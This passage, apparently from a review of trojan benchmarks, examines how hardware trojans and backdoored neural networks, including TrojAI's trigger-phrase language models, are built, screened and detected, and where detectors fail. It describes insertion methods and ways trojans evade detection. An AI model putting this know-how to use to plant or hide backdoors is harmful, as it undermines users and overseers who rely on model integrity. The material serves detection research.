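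These checks establish that some combination can fire the trigger, but Cruz and colleagues don't describe testing whether the payload's effect reaches an output. They estimate how hard each net is to observe, but use that estimate to judge how closely a candidate resembles other trojans. Their main result also measures resemblance. At least one of MIMIC's top five candidates belonged to the intended group of similar trojans about 80% of the time, compared with about 6% without the learned models.

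Gohil and colleagues object that developers tested their detectors on randomly placed trojans, which a real attacker would have no reason to use. Their tool, ATTRITION, uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to build a trigger one rare net at a time. The tool loses 1,000 points for adding a net that is incompatible with those already chosen and gains 500 for a finished trigger that test patterns are unlikely to fire. Running a SAT solver on every set of nets would take too long, so the tool checks pairs. For a MIPS processor with 1,005 rare nets, this takes 504,510 checks, compared with well over 100 million for groups of three.

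Checking nets in pairs can miss a conflict among three. For example, the nets a XOR b, b XOR c and a XOR c are each 1 when their two inputs differ. Any two of them can be 1 together, but all three can't, because three bits can't all be different. A satisfiability check on the finished trojan would catch such cases, and Gohil and colleagues also ran one on both their own trojans and the randomly placed ones.

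That check matters because they score an attack by the share of trojans that a set of test patterns fails to trigger. A trojan with a dead trigger would always count as a success for the attacker, so if 20% of the trojans had dead triggers, at least 20% would escape any set of patterns. On average, 14% of the random trojans and 75% of ATTRITION's escaped TARMAC, which they treat as the state of the art in generating such patterns.

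The evaluation assumes full scan, so for most of these trojans it is unclear whether an attacker could fire them from outside. Gohil and colleagues address this in two case studies on the mor1kx processor, listing a short sequence of instructions that fires each trojan. One trojan gives a program extra privileges, and the other traps the processor in an endless loop.

*An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (Saravanan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest acceptance rule of the three. The framework hides trojans inside the standard cells of a library, so the netlist doesn't change. It first discards cells whose rare input combination is unreachable or redundant. It then keeps a trojan only if the trigger is reachable, the payload can reach an output or another observable point, and the cell otherwise behaves like the original. The ATPG program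 TestMAX checks the trigger conditions.

Saravanan and colleagues don't report how many candidates they discarded, though that number would have shown how often a rare condition is impossible. Their triggers fire only after a sequence of rare events. A test pattern can show that one event is possible, but not that the whole sequence can occur in the right order, and they don't explain how they checked the sequence.

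They report that none of the detection methods they tried found the trojans. The methods that only read the netlist could not have found them, since the clean and trojaned netlists are identical.

### Trojans written by language models

Since 2024, researchers have also used language models to write trojans in RTL. Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing GHOST*, give the most useful failure rates. They asked GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B for three kinds of trojan in each of three circuits: a memory controller, an AES cipher and a serial port. They compiled each result and ran the host's original test bench. If the host still worked, they tried to fire the trojan with a test bench written by hand, and then repeated the attempt after synthesis. Only designs that passed one stage went on to the next. Their percentages imply these counts:

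| Model | Attempts | Compiled | Host still worked | Trojan fired | Fired after synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **27** | **24** | **21** | **15** | **14** |

Although 89% of the attempts compiled, only 52% produced a trojan that worked after synthesis. The compilation rate was the same for all three models, so it doesn't show which of them could write a working trojan. Six of the 21 designs that compiled and left the host intact never fired. Anyone who checked only for compilation and an intact host could have mistaken these six for very stealthy trojans. Faruque and colleagues list unsatisfiable triggers among Llama 3's faults, but they don't say how many of the failures had that cause. A failed test bench can't prove that a trigger is unsatisfiable, because its author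 may have missed the right input.

Some of the 14 working trojans are easy to fire because the model added a control for that purpose. Four have external triggers. In one, GPT-4 gave the AES circuit a new input pin called secret_trigger and a new 128-bit output called trojan_out, which delivers the key. This trojan would fail Krieg's stealthiness test because a buyer would see the extra pins. Faruque and colleagues also report that all 14 evaded hw2vec, a machine-learning detector, but on the five AES trojans the detector reached its four-hour time limit without producing a result.

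After synthesis, the trigger of AES-T800 no longer depends on its input sequence. *SENTAUR* (2024) used GPT-4 to write a replacement that responds to a sequence of four inputs. In a simulation of the synthesized circuit, the trigger signal went to 1 after that sequence. The repair worked for this one trigger, which had no payload attached.

Hand-written tests are impractical for much larger collections. *TrojanLoC* (2025) introduces a dataset of more than 16,000 trojaned Verilog designs written by GPT-4.1. Each entry includes the clean code, the altered code, labels for the changed lines, and a description of the trojan's type and purpose. That list doesn't include an input that fires the trigger. Writing the test benches by hand would take about 2,700 hours at ten minutes each, so checking a dataset of this size would need a SAT solver or a model checker.

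*TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector to guide the language model. The model writes a trojan and gets up to four attempts to repair any errors. If the detector flags the result, the model receives the detector's confidence scores and gets up to four attempts at a stealthier version. Its prompt includes an instruction to change the circuit's data-flow graph as little as possible.

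The test benches in this procedure check that the host still works, and the method section doesn't describe one that fires the trojan. A trojan that can never fire would pass the host's test bench, and the loop has no way to reject it if the detector misses it. Sreekumar and colleagues describe their trojans as functionally correct and report that up to 68.75% evaded detection. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the trojans can fire.

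The best reported success rate is in *CITADEL* (Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026). A person chose a signal to attack and a weakness from a public catalogue, and GPT-5 then wrote the trojan. All 15 trojans, spread over five designs, compiled, left the host working in random tests, and fired under hand-written test benches both before and after synthesis. Thangellamudi and colleagues mention no failed attempts with GPT-5. They say that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 often produced unstable logic or triggers that fired too easily, but they give no counts. They also claim to have verified "formal trigger reachability", although the procedure they describe relies on simulation. The lack of a formal proof hardly matters for these 15 trojans, because the tests already showed that they can be triggered from the input pins.

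The printed AES trojan may instead fire too easily. It can fire when a new block arrives while the circuit is idle. Three groups of four bits in the block must have fixed values, and a fourth group must match a pattern that depends on four bits of the key. A random block meets these conditions with probability 1 in 65,536. When the trojan fires, the circuit encrypts the previous block again instead of the new one.

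An attacker who can choose the blocks but doesn't know the key needs at most 16 attempts to fire the trojan. But because AES blocks are 16 bytes long, encrypting random data would also fire it about once per megabyte. If the 100,000 random tests had all been separate encryptions that started from idle, the trojan should have fired once or twice. Either chance kept it from firing, or many of the test inputs could not have fired it.

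## Repeated circuits and missing clean circuits in hardware suites

Trust-Hub's builders put many of their trojans into the same few circuits. Of the 82 designs in Krieg's results table, 25 are versions of one RS232 serial port. Even if all 25 trojans worked, they would test a detector on much the same circuit 25 times.

The repetition matters most for detectors that learn from examples. Their developers usually split one suite into training and test data, so versions of the same circuit can appear in both. A detector may then score well because its training data included most of the circuit it is tested on.

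### Sixteen netlists from five circuits

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, measured this advantage. They trained classifiers to pick out the trojan gates in 16 Trust-Hub netlists, which have 49,124 gates in total, of which 340 (0.69%) belong to trojans. The netlists fall into only five families, each made up of versions of one host circuit. Seven are versions of the serial port, and the other nine are versions of four standard academic test circuits: s15850 (one), s35932 (three), s38417 (three) and s38584 (two).

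Thirty-six numerical features describe each gate. Thirteen give its place in the circuit, such as its number of inputs and its distance from the nearest flip-flop. Sixteen give its type, and seven come from a simulation of how often nearby signals are 1 or change value. The classifiers were logistic regression, which adds up weighted features; random forest, which averages 400 decision trees; and XGBoost, which builds trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

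Xiao and colleagues then kept everything else fixed and divided the data in three ways:

- They pooled the gates from all 16 netlists, split them into ten parts, and tested on each part after training on the other nine.
- They held out one netlist and trained on the other 15, which usually included other versions of the same host.
- They held out a whole family, so the training data contained no version of the host.

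A classifier that flags nothing would be right about 99.3% of these gates, so accuracy is a poor measure. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged gates that really belong to a trojan:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 if the classifier flags every trojan gate and no others, and 0 if it finds none. Average precision (AP) is a related measure that covers all thresholds. Xiao and colleagues calculated both for each family and averaged the five results, so the small serial port counts as much as a family with ten times as many gates.

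| Classifier | Pooled gates (F1 / AP) | One netlist held out (F1 / AP) | One family held out (F1 / AP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.914 / 0.978 | 0.636 / 0.851 | 0.460 / 0.577 |
| XGBoost | 0.946 / 0.976 | 0.732 / 0.817 | 0.464 / 0.544 |
| Logistic regression | 0.286 / 0.778 | 0.227 / 0.663 | 0.246 / 0.609 |

Both tree methods lost about half their F1 on new host circuits. Their AP fell too, so a better threshold would not have fixed the problem.

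The main cause is that different versions of a circuit share nearly all their clean gates. In the four families with more than one version, 46,626 of the 46,628 clean gates have the same name as a gate in another version. The classifiers never see these names. A shared name doesn't guarantee identical surroundings, as Xiao and colleagues point out, but a gate's type, inputs and distances tend to stay the same when someone adds a small trojan elsewhere.

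Repeated clean gates may not explain all of the loss in performance. Random forest's false-positive rate stayed below 0.4% throughout, while its recall fell from 85% to 57% and then to 39%, so most of the loss came from missed trojan gates. The trojans in this set average about 21 gates. With pooled gates, the classifier trains on about 19 gates of a trojan and is tested on the other two. Holding out s35932 also removes a third of all the gates from the training data, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of having less data from the effect of losing a familiar host.

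### How far the result goes

F1 fell in all five families for both tree methods. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of five results in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is the p-value that Xiao and colleagues report for their sign test. With five families, the p-value can't be smaller, so the test could never have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. The five results also aren't fully independent, because each classifier trains on four of the same five families. Xiao and colleagues therefore make no claim about hardware in general, other cell libraries or industrial designs.

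Within this set, the finding is fairly robust. The drop remained with different random seeds, with the gate-type features removed, and with three netlists left out whose files had needed a repair or an assumption. Leaving out those netlists lowered the random forest's scores to 0.680 with pooled gates and 0.358 with a family held out.

Results also differ a lot between families. When each family was held out, the three classifiers found 92% to 100% of the trojan gates in s15850 but only 11% to 20% of those in s38584. For the serial port, recall ranged from 7% for random forest to 63% for logistic regression. With only five families and results this varied, adding a sixth could change the average considerably.

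All 16 files are netlists, and Krieg could almost never fire the triggers in files of this kind. The scores therefore measure how well a classifier finds the added gates, whether or not those gates ever do anything.

### Do other detectors transfer better?

Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026), in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, ran similar tests on 30 netlists from the same five families, using only five features per gate. When they pooled the gates, XGBoost found 50 of 72 trojan gates and raised 54 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.568. When they held out each family in turn, it found about 17 of 358 trojan gates and raised more than 600 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.033. Random forest's F1 fell from 0.555 to 0.003.

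When a single netlist was held out, F1 was 0.80 for the serial port and 0.06 for the four academic circuits. The 22 serial-port files contain only 11 trojan designs, each built with two manufacturing technologies, so the training data usually still included the held-out design in the other technology. Most of the academic circuits also had other versions in the training data, but their scores were still low. In the three versions of s35932, XGBoost flagged no clean gates but missed 57 of the 59 trojan gates. Training on other versions of a circuit may help a model recognise the clean gates without helping it find an unfamiliar trojan.

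There is evidence on the other side as well. Mahfuz, Gaikwad and colleagues (2025), in *SALTY*, list eight earlier detectors and mark six of them as trained on the same circuit family they were tested on. Their own detector uses a graph neural network, which learns from each wire together with its neighbours, and they report good results on families it had not seen. An earlier attempt at the same kind of test, by Lashen, Alrahis and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanSAINT*, did less well. These are the average results with the family kept out of training:

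| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (Xiao and colleagues) | 39% | 0.3% |
| XGBoost (Xiao and colleagues) | 55% | 0.7% |
| Logistic regression (Xiao and colleagues) | 69% | 6.1% |
| TrojanSAINT | 78% | 15% |
| SALTY | 98% | 1.9% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the sets of netlists and the ways of averaging differ. TrojanSAINT also did worse on some circuits than its overall result suggests. In RS232-T1400, it found about 12 of 13 trojan gates but flagged half of the 202 clean ones, even with some advantage from a threshold that Lashen and colleagues chose using other versions of the same serial port. Under the more lenient test common in the literature, which uses the same circuit to choose the threshold and calculate the final score, TrojanSAINT's recall rose to 98% and its false-positive rate fell to 4%.

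SALTY's result suggests that richer information about a gate's surroundings can overcome much of the problem. However, Mahfuz and colleagues show that its recall depends heavily on how large a neighbourhood it examines, averaging 70% with a setting of 5, 98% with 7 and 91% with 10. These averages come from the same circuits as the main result, which uses 7, so some of the advantage may come from choosing the best setting after seeing the results.

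### Trojans that resemble one another

Repetition among the trojans causes a similar problem, even for a detector that needs no training. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) describes a method that traces where secret data can go, and reports success on all twelve Trust-Hub circuits it tested. The method finds AES-T200, T700, T900 and T1100 in the same way as AES-T100, because all five have the same payload in the same AES circuit. AES-T100 is always on, while AES-T700 waits for a particular block, but the method follows the leaked key to an output and doesn't depend on the trigger. For this method, the five detections are close to one detection repeated five times, though the same circuits could be more varied tests for a detector that looks for triggers.

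The triggers also share a feature. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design*, Haider, Jin and van Dijk (2016) distinguish the condition that sets off a trojan from the signal that then switches on its payload, and call the number of wires in that signal d. A comparator that checks 128 input bits but switches on the payload through a single wire has a d of 1.

They worked out d for about 40 Trust-Hub trojans, nearly half of them in the serial port, and every one had d = 1. This group includes trojans that have a trigger, deliver the payload through ordinary outputs, and sit in circuits whose correct behaviour is exactly predictable.

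A single trigger wire is a useful clue because it normally keeps the same value until the trojan fires. A detector can run many tests and flag any wire that never changes. Haider and colleagues describe a trojan that defeats this approach with a four-bit counter and two wires. Its payload starts only when the two wires differ, which first happens on the 14th clock cycle, when the counter reaches 1101. Both wires change repeatedly before then, so neither looks suspicious on its own.

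A detector could therefore find all 40 trojans and still miss a simple variation with d = 2. The FANCI and VeriTrust papers reported detecting all the Trust-Hub trojans, but other researchers then designed trojans, called DeTrust, that evade both methods. Haider and colleagues note that the DeTrust example has d = 2.

The 40 trojans differ in how long the payload takes to reach an output, from zero to eight clock cycles. Haider and colleagues classified the trojans from the structure of the circuits, so the group can include trojans that don't work. One example is wb_conmax-T100, whose trigger Krieg found could never fire.

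They did exclude some entries that have no real payload. One is RS232-T1800, which adds three inverters to waste energy. They say synthesis would remove these inverters, and the files that Whitten and colleagues used are consistent with that. The version of RS232-T1800 in one manufacturing technology has three trojan gates, but the version in the other has none, so the second may be a clean circuit labeled as a trojan.

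### Suites with no clean circuits

A suite of only trojaned circuits can't show how often a detector raises a false alarm on a clean one. A detector that labeled every circuit as trojaned would get a recall of 100%. Gate-level detectors are less affected by this problem, because every trojaned netlist also contains hundreds or thousands of clean gates. But the suite still wouldn't test them on a circuit where they should flag nothing.

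Even when a dataset includes clean circuits, it may have too few. *TROJAN-GUARD* (2025) reports an average precision of 98.66%, recall of 92.3% and accuracy of 92.4% for its best detector, on a dataset in which clean designs are the minority. These averages imply that roughly 85% of the designs contain trojans. A detector that labeled every design a trojan would then have an accuracy of about 85% and an F1 of about 0.92, compared with the reported 0.946.

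Generated datasets can solve part of the problem by including the clean host circuit for each trojaned design, as *TrojanLoC* does. Its 16,000 trojaned designs come from about 4,000 clean circuits, so each host appears about four times with a trojan. Anyone who trains a detector on them would still have to keep all versions of a host together in either the training set or the test set.

### Mixing rewritten clean and trojaned circuits

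In *The Seeker's Dilemma*, Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues (2024) compare trojan detection to hide-and-seek in which the hider may have hidden nothing. Their benchmark, Seeker1, starts from eight small academic circuits without memory. They made 100 trojaned versions of each with their own insertion tool. They used ABC, an open-source program for optimising logic, to rewrite both the clean and the trojaned circuits in 18 ways.

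The rewriting changes a circuit's structure but not what it computes. For example, a AND (b AND (c AND d)) uses three levels of gates. The program can replace it with (a AND b) AND (c AND d), which gives the same result with two levels. After many such changes, the trojan's gates no longer form a recognisable block in the file.

Sarihi and colleagues keep the proportion of trojaned circuits in the released benchmark secret. They propose that judges hold the answers for three years and score submissions once a month, so that developers can't tune their detectors by repeated guessing. But the data for their own tests are very unbalanced. Eight hosts, with 100 trojans per host and 18 rewritings of each circuit, make 14,400 trojaned netlists but only 144 clean ones. They added 19 clean circuits from another collection to test for false alarms.

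The rewriting also seems to have removed a trace left by inserting the trojans. When Sarihi and colleagues reduced each original circuit's 200 features to two coordinates and plotted them, a straight line could separate the clean circuits from the trojaned ones. The machine-learning detector hw2vec found nearly all the trojans in these original circuits. After both kinds of circuit had gone through the same rewriting, the clean ones were scattered among the trojaned ones.

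Sarihi and colleagues trained hw2vec on 26 trojaned and 11 clean circuits, mostly from Trust-Hub. Its recall on the rewritten circuits ranged from 0% to 80%, depending on the host and the rewriting method. When they added 16 clean circuits to the training data, the range fell to between 0% and 20%. Part of the loss may reflect how little the rewritten circuits resemble the training data, but such a large change from 16 extra examples suggests that the detector had learned little about trojans themselves.

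*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2024), a shorter paper on the same benchmark, gives false-positive rates for the clean rewritten circuits. The average was 80% for the host c5315, 45% for c7552, 40% for c6288 and below 20% for the others. These three are among the four hosts in which hw2vec found the most trojans. Its recall never exceeded 80% on any rewritten circuit, so a flag on c5315 was no evidence of a trojan. In a suite with only trojaned circuits, the detections on c5315 would have counted as successes.

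The other two detectors, DETERRENT and RL_HT_DETECT, apply test patterns and compare the outputs with those of a trusted clean copy. They raise no false alarms, and rewriting the circuit doesn't affect them because it still computes the same thing. Any trojan they detect has fired and changed an output, which proves that the trojan works. However, they need the clean copy, which a buyer may not have.

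To compare all three, Sarihi and colleagues use a confidence value that combines the false-positive rate (FP) with the share of trojans missed (FN):

confidence = (1 − FP) / (1/α + FN)

Here α is how much worse it is to miss a trojan than to raise a false alarm. With α set to 10, a perfect detector scores 10, and one that never flags anything scores 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The reported averages were 5.55 for RL_HT_DETECT, 1.31 for DETERRENT, and, for hw2vec, 3.33 with the smaller training set and 1.66 with the larger one. By this measure, DETERRENT did only slightly better than a detector that never flags anything.

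The figures for hw2vec are too high to come from the rewritten circuits alone. The second version's recall on those circuits was at most 20%, so even without false alarms it could score no more than 1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 1.11. The averages probably include the original circuits, where it found nearly every trojan. RL_HT_DETECT's lead also calls for some caution, because the same research group developed both that detector and the tool that inserted the trojans.

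## How the TrojAI program built and screened its trojaned models

TrojAI is the largest benchmark for detecting trojans in neural networks. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models in its 27 datasets, which are called rounds. Roughly half of the models are trojaned, and the builders trained many of the models from scratch, whereas most of the hardware suites have few clean circuits and reuse the same few hosts. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the program in 2020 and paid several teams to develop detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests and made the models with three other research institutions.

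The models include classifiers of traffic signs, film reviews and malware, agents that move through simple games, and language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The largest round, from March 2021, has 2,664 models that classify reviews as positive or negative. The three language-model rounds have 194 models between them, which make up 1% of the total but take up a quarter of the storage.

A detector received a finished model and returned the probability that it contained a trojan. For each round, NIST published a labelled training set but kept a test set, and usually a third "holdout" set, on its own machines. NIST ran the teams' software on virtual machines without internet access. This prevented teams from inspecting the test models by hand, because the program's goal was to develop detectors that work automatically. A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours.

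### How the testers planted a trigger

In the early rounds, the testers pasted artificial traffic signs onto photographs of streets. They planted a trojan by adding a coloured polygon to some of the training images and changing their labels.

Some triggers worked on every class of sign and others on only one. Some worked only in a particular colour or position, and a few recoloured the whole picture like a photo filter. A model could have up to four triggers. In later rounds, the payload could be something other than a wrong label. For example, an object detector would mark every zebra in a herd except the one with the trigger on it.

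The testers also considered whether an attacker could produce the trigger, a question that the builders of many hardware trojans neglected. In one game, an agent has to cross a grid to a green square without stepping into lava. The first triggers for this game rescaled the numbers that describe the agent's surroundings, often to values that the game never produces, so an attacker would have had to tamper with the signal between the agent's sensors and its network. In a later version, the trigger was five lava squares in the shape of a cross, which can occur by chance in a random layout. For a round on malicious PDF files, the testers discarded any set of altered file properties that could not belong to a valid PDF.

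### Triggers on the wrong signs

Suppose a polygon is meant to make a network read sign 2 as sign 3. If every training image with a polygon is labeled "3", the network can learn that a polygon means sign 3, whatever sign is underneath. Its attack success rate (ASR) on sign 2 would still be high, but the trojan would not match its description.

To prevent this, the testers also put the polygon on other signs and kept the correct labels. The network had to classify sign 5 with a polygon as sign 5, so it had to learn the combination of sign and polygon. They also used triggers with the wrong colour or position for the same purpose. Some detectors may miss a trojan trained this way. For example, trigger inversion may search for one pattern that makes the network classify every sign as sign 3, but there may be no such pattern if the polygon works only on sign 2.

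The other controls were meant to separate trojans from ordinary errors. A badly trained network that keeps confusing two signs can look as if it has a trojan. A sound network can too, because someone with access to its weights can usually compute a small change to an image that makes the network give a wrong answer (an adversarial example). The testers therefore made their models as accurate as they could and trained them to resist adversarial examples. This only partly worked. Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major issue throughout the program, and the teams had to add filters to remove them.

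The testers' results suggest that the models' accuracy affected how hard the test was. In the April 2021 round of review classifiers, the better detectors were right on 93% of the models with accuracy below about 85%, and on 88% of the more accurate ones. In a February 2023 round of object-detection models, the figures were 90% for the less accurate models and 79% for the others. However, in the February 2021 traffic-sign round, trojaned models that were less accurate on triggered images were harder to detect. These are only correlations, since the testers didn't set each model's accuracy in advance.

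The evidence on how adversarial training affects detection is also mixed. In the April 2021 and September 2022 rounds, it changed the detectors' accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. But *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing detectors did much worse on adversarially trained trojaned models. The results may differ because the TrojAI teams had developed their detectors on examples from the rounds in which they were tested.

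### Which models qualified

The testers trained more models than they needed and checked them before releasing a round. For the March 2021 round, NIST's *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021* gives a minimum accuracy of 80% for the model and 95% for the trigger's effect.

In the April 2024 round of language models, a poisoned model qualified only if each of its triggers had an ASR above 0.95. Requiring only an average above 0.95 would have been weaker, because a reliable trigger could have offset a weaker one. The model also had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Guessing gives 0.25, so this requirement mainly excluded models badly damaged by fine-tuning.

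For the August 2023 round, in which models answer questions by quoting from a passage, the F1 score, which measures how much a model's answer overlaps with the expected one, had to exceed 0.75 both with and without the trigger. Figures from Reese and colleagues imply that 115 of the 120 trojaned models in the test set scored about 0.96 or higher on triggered questions.

The November 2023 round, on Android malware, seems to have been less strict. The trigger was a set of app properties meant to make malware look harmless. In 19 of the 60 trojaned test models, the trigger's recorded success rate at evading detection was below about 17%. In 18 of the 60, a clean model missed at least 87% of the malware with the trigger. A trigger that works almost as often on a clean model as on the trojaned one is closer to an adversarial example than to a backdoor, even if its success rate on the trojaned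 model is very high.

In two rounds, teams had to remove trojans from models instead of detecting them, so the score itself depended on the ASR. For an image classifier, it was:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

If a repair reduces the ASR from 96% to 24% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675. For language models, MMLU replaced accuracy. An inert trojan with an ASR of zero would have no fidelity score, because the formula would divide by zero.

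### 28,235 leftovers and some wrong labels

Reese and colleagues list another 28,235 models that the testers trained but did not use. Some failed the accuracy criteria and others were surplus, so the total does not show how many failed. These leftovers come from ten rounds that used 9,243 models, which puts the rejection rate in those rounds between zero (if all the leftovers were surplus) and 75% (if all had failed). The March 2021 round alone accounts for 15,464 of them. A round from October 2024, with agents that drive a simulated vehicle, has 240 leftovers and 240 models in use, which looks more like planned surplus than failures.

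A breakdown of the leftover models would have shown how often attempts to plant a trojan in a neural network fail. The best comparable figure for hardware comes from Faruque and colleagues, who used language models to create hardware trojans and got a working one in 14 of 27 attempts.

Some invalid models passed the screening. NIST told participants that, because of a software bug, four models in the first round were labeled "poisoned" but had no trigger. Two were in the training set and two in the test set. The test set had 100 models, so if half were meant to be trojaned, the two without triggers would be 4% of that half.

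The opposite mistake occurred in the March 2021 round, where some of the models labelled clean were poisoned. Reese and colleagues left that round out of their later analysis because of the mislabelling and because the teams had solved it immediately. Testing for ASR can't easily prevent this mistake, because a model labelled clean comes with no trigger to test. Trying the triggers from the round's other models would catch some mislabelled models, but not those with a trigger that nobody had recorded.

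### "Mercury laboratory thermometer"

For the April 2024 language models, the testers used fixed phrases as triggers and trained the model to give a fixed response to each. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". The words "laboratory thermometer" rarely follow "mercury" in ordinary text, but they did so repeatedly in the fine-tuning examples, so the trojaned model completed the phrase when a prompt ended in "mercury".

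This made the trigger easy to find. A detector could prompt a model with single words and look for a continuation that was far more likely than it should have been. The same method would flag a model that had memorised the phrase but never learned the payload, so the completion is an insertion trace. An attacker who fine-tuned a model in the same way would leave the same trace, so a detector that relies on it could catch that attacker but might miss one who used a different training method to insert the trigger.

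The testers responded by changing the payload. They used a Llama model to write new training examples in which the trigger changes the meaning of the answer instead of producing a set phrase. In one version, the trojaned model answers the user's question correctly and then advertises a fictional product. It also wrote advertisements that were not in its training data. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, so part of the trace may have remained. In the October 2024 round of instruction-following models, no submitted detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.6. The testers had also changed other things, including the number of test models, so the new payload may not be the only reason for the low scores.

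Fine-tuning can also leave a trace in the weights. It changes an existing model's weights only slightly, whereas two networks trained from different random starting points have very different weights even if both are clean. A detector that has the original model can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned model and examine the difference, which Reese and colleagues say makes detection significantly easier.

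For this reason, the testers trained from scratch whenever they could. For object detection, they started from published models. They did the same for all the language-model rounds, because training even a small language model from scratch takes so much computing power. This shortcut may be realistic, since an attacker might download a popular model, add a trojan and upload the result under a similar name, and a buyer who recognised the original could make the same comparison. But the benchmark tests this method fairly only if the clean models have had a similar amount of harmless fine-tuning. Otherwise, a detector could score well just by detecting that a model had been fine-tuned.

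Planting a trojan may also slightly reduce a model's accuracy. Mirzaei and colleagues found that trojaned classifiers were slightly less accurate on clean test images than clean classifiers were. Requiring every model to meet a minimum accuracy limits this difference but doesn't remove it, since the trojaned models could still cluster just above the minimum.

### Did the detectors learn the benchmark?

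The testers checked whether detectors scored well without being generally useful, either because they had memorised the published training models or because they worked only on the kind of model in one round.

TrojAI first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which for each model is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct label. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693. To beat an early round, a team needed an average below about 0.345, which is equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of about 71% every time. The program later switched to ROC-AUC because cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that teams were spending a lot of time adjusting their probabilities.

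The testers checked for memorisation by running the February 2021 detectors on that round's training, test and holdout models. The clearest example came from the team Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, whose second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on the other two sets. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the others, and it beat the round. For the three groups of submissions that Reese and colleagues show, scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not learned the test set through repeated submissions.

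This comparison can't reveal a trace of the insertion process that all three sets share. If the testers' software had left the same trace in every trojaned model, a detector that found only that trace would do equally well on all three sets.

Running detectors on models from other rounds is a better check, although the testers could do this only for three rounds of traffic signs. These are the results for Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, whose detectors transferred best:

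| Detectors submitted for | August 2020 models | December 2020 models | February 2021 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Good | Slight transfer | Poor |
| December 2020 | Good in several cases | Good | Poor |
| February 2021 | Good in some cases | Fairly reasonable | Good |

Reese and colleagues see this as a success for the program, because the later detectors worked on more rounds. But by February 2021 the team already had the training models from the two earlier rounds, so good results on those rounds may show only that it kept what had worked before. A detector facing an unfamiliar trojan is more like the August and December detectors when they were tested on later models, and none of those transferred well to February 2021. ARM-UCSD's December detectors did well on their own round and poorly on the other two.

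Xiao and colleagues found a similar loss when they tested hardware detectors on unfamiliar circuits. But TrojAI's rounds differ in several ways at once, including the triggers and network designs, so it is harder to tell which change caused the loss.

### Twelve test models

The April 2024 language-model round had 12 models for training and 12 for testing. If half of the test models were trojaned, they form 36 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, and each pair that a detector ranks in the wrong order lowers its ROC-AUC by almost 0.03. A detector guessing at random would score at least 0.8 about once in 21 attempts. At one submission every 12 hours, a team could expect to reach that score by luck in less than two weeks.

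The standard deviation of the ROC-AUC of a detector that guesses at random is about 0.17 with 12 models, but 0.03 with the 288 test models of February 2021. Reese and colleagues left the April 2024 round out of their analysis of what makes trojans hard to detect, because 12 models were too few. None of the three language-model rounds had a holdout set, so nobody can repeat the check for overfitting on them.

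The testers reduced the training sets partly to encourage detectors that could adapt to a new kind of model from very few examples. Some rounds provided only one clean and one trojaned model. Computing time was also a constraint, since even a fairly simple image classifier took 5 to 10 hours to train on one A100, a data-centre processor. Reese and colleagues estimate that the settings in the February 2021 round allow about 900 million different models, of which they could analyse about 300.

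A larger round can still give a misleading average if it has too many or too few trojans of one type. In the May 2021 round, where models pick out names in text, 48 of the 384 test models had a trigger type called "word1". The better detectors flagged only 47% of these but classified 90% of the remaining models correctly. Without that trigger type, the same detectors would have looked considerably better.

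### What an academic suite reports

University researchers usually work with far fewer models but publish more about each attack. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) present *TrojanZoo*, an open platform that includes 8 ways of planting a backdoor in image classifiers and 14 defences. They write that most studies describe an attack only by its ASR and the loss of accuracy on clean inputs, which they consider too little to show how an attack trades one against the other. Their platform calculates six measures of attack performance and ten of defence usefulness.

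TrojAI's minimum scores don't measure how much accuracy a trojaned model has lost compared with its clean host. If a host is 95% accurate and its trojaned copy is only 81% accurate, the copy would pass an 80% minimum even though planting the trojan had clearly damaged it.

Pang and colleagues acknowledge that TrojAI has a much larger pool of models than their own platform, *TrojanZoo*, and covers more kinds of data. But TrojAI's attacks are fixed, and participants don't know which attack produced which test model, so it is hard to find out what a given detector misses. On *TrojanZoo*, a researcher can choose the attack and redesign it to avoid a particular defence. Most of the individual defences that Pang and colleagues tested were vulnerable to such redesigned attacks.

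The same openness makes it easier to tune a detector to the known attacks. TrojAI kept its test sets hidden to prevent this. A benchmark could keep its models secret during the competition and then publish each one with its trigger, its ASR and the host's results on the same inputs.

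## Detectors tested on triggers that work only some of the time

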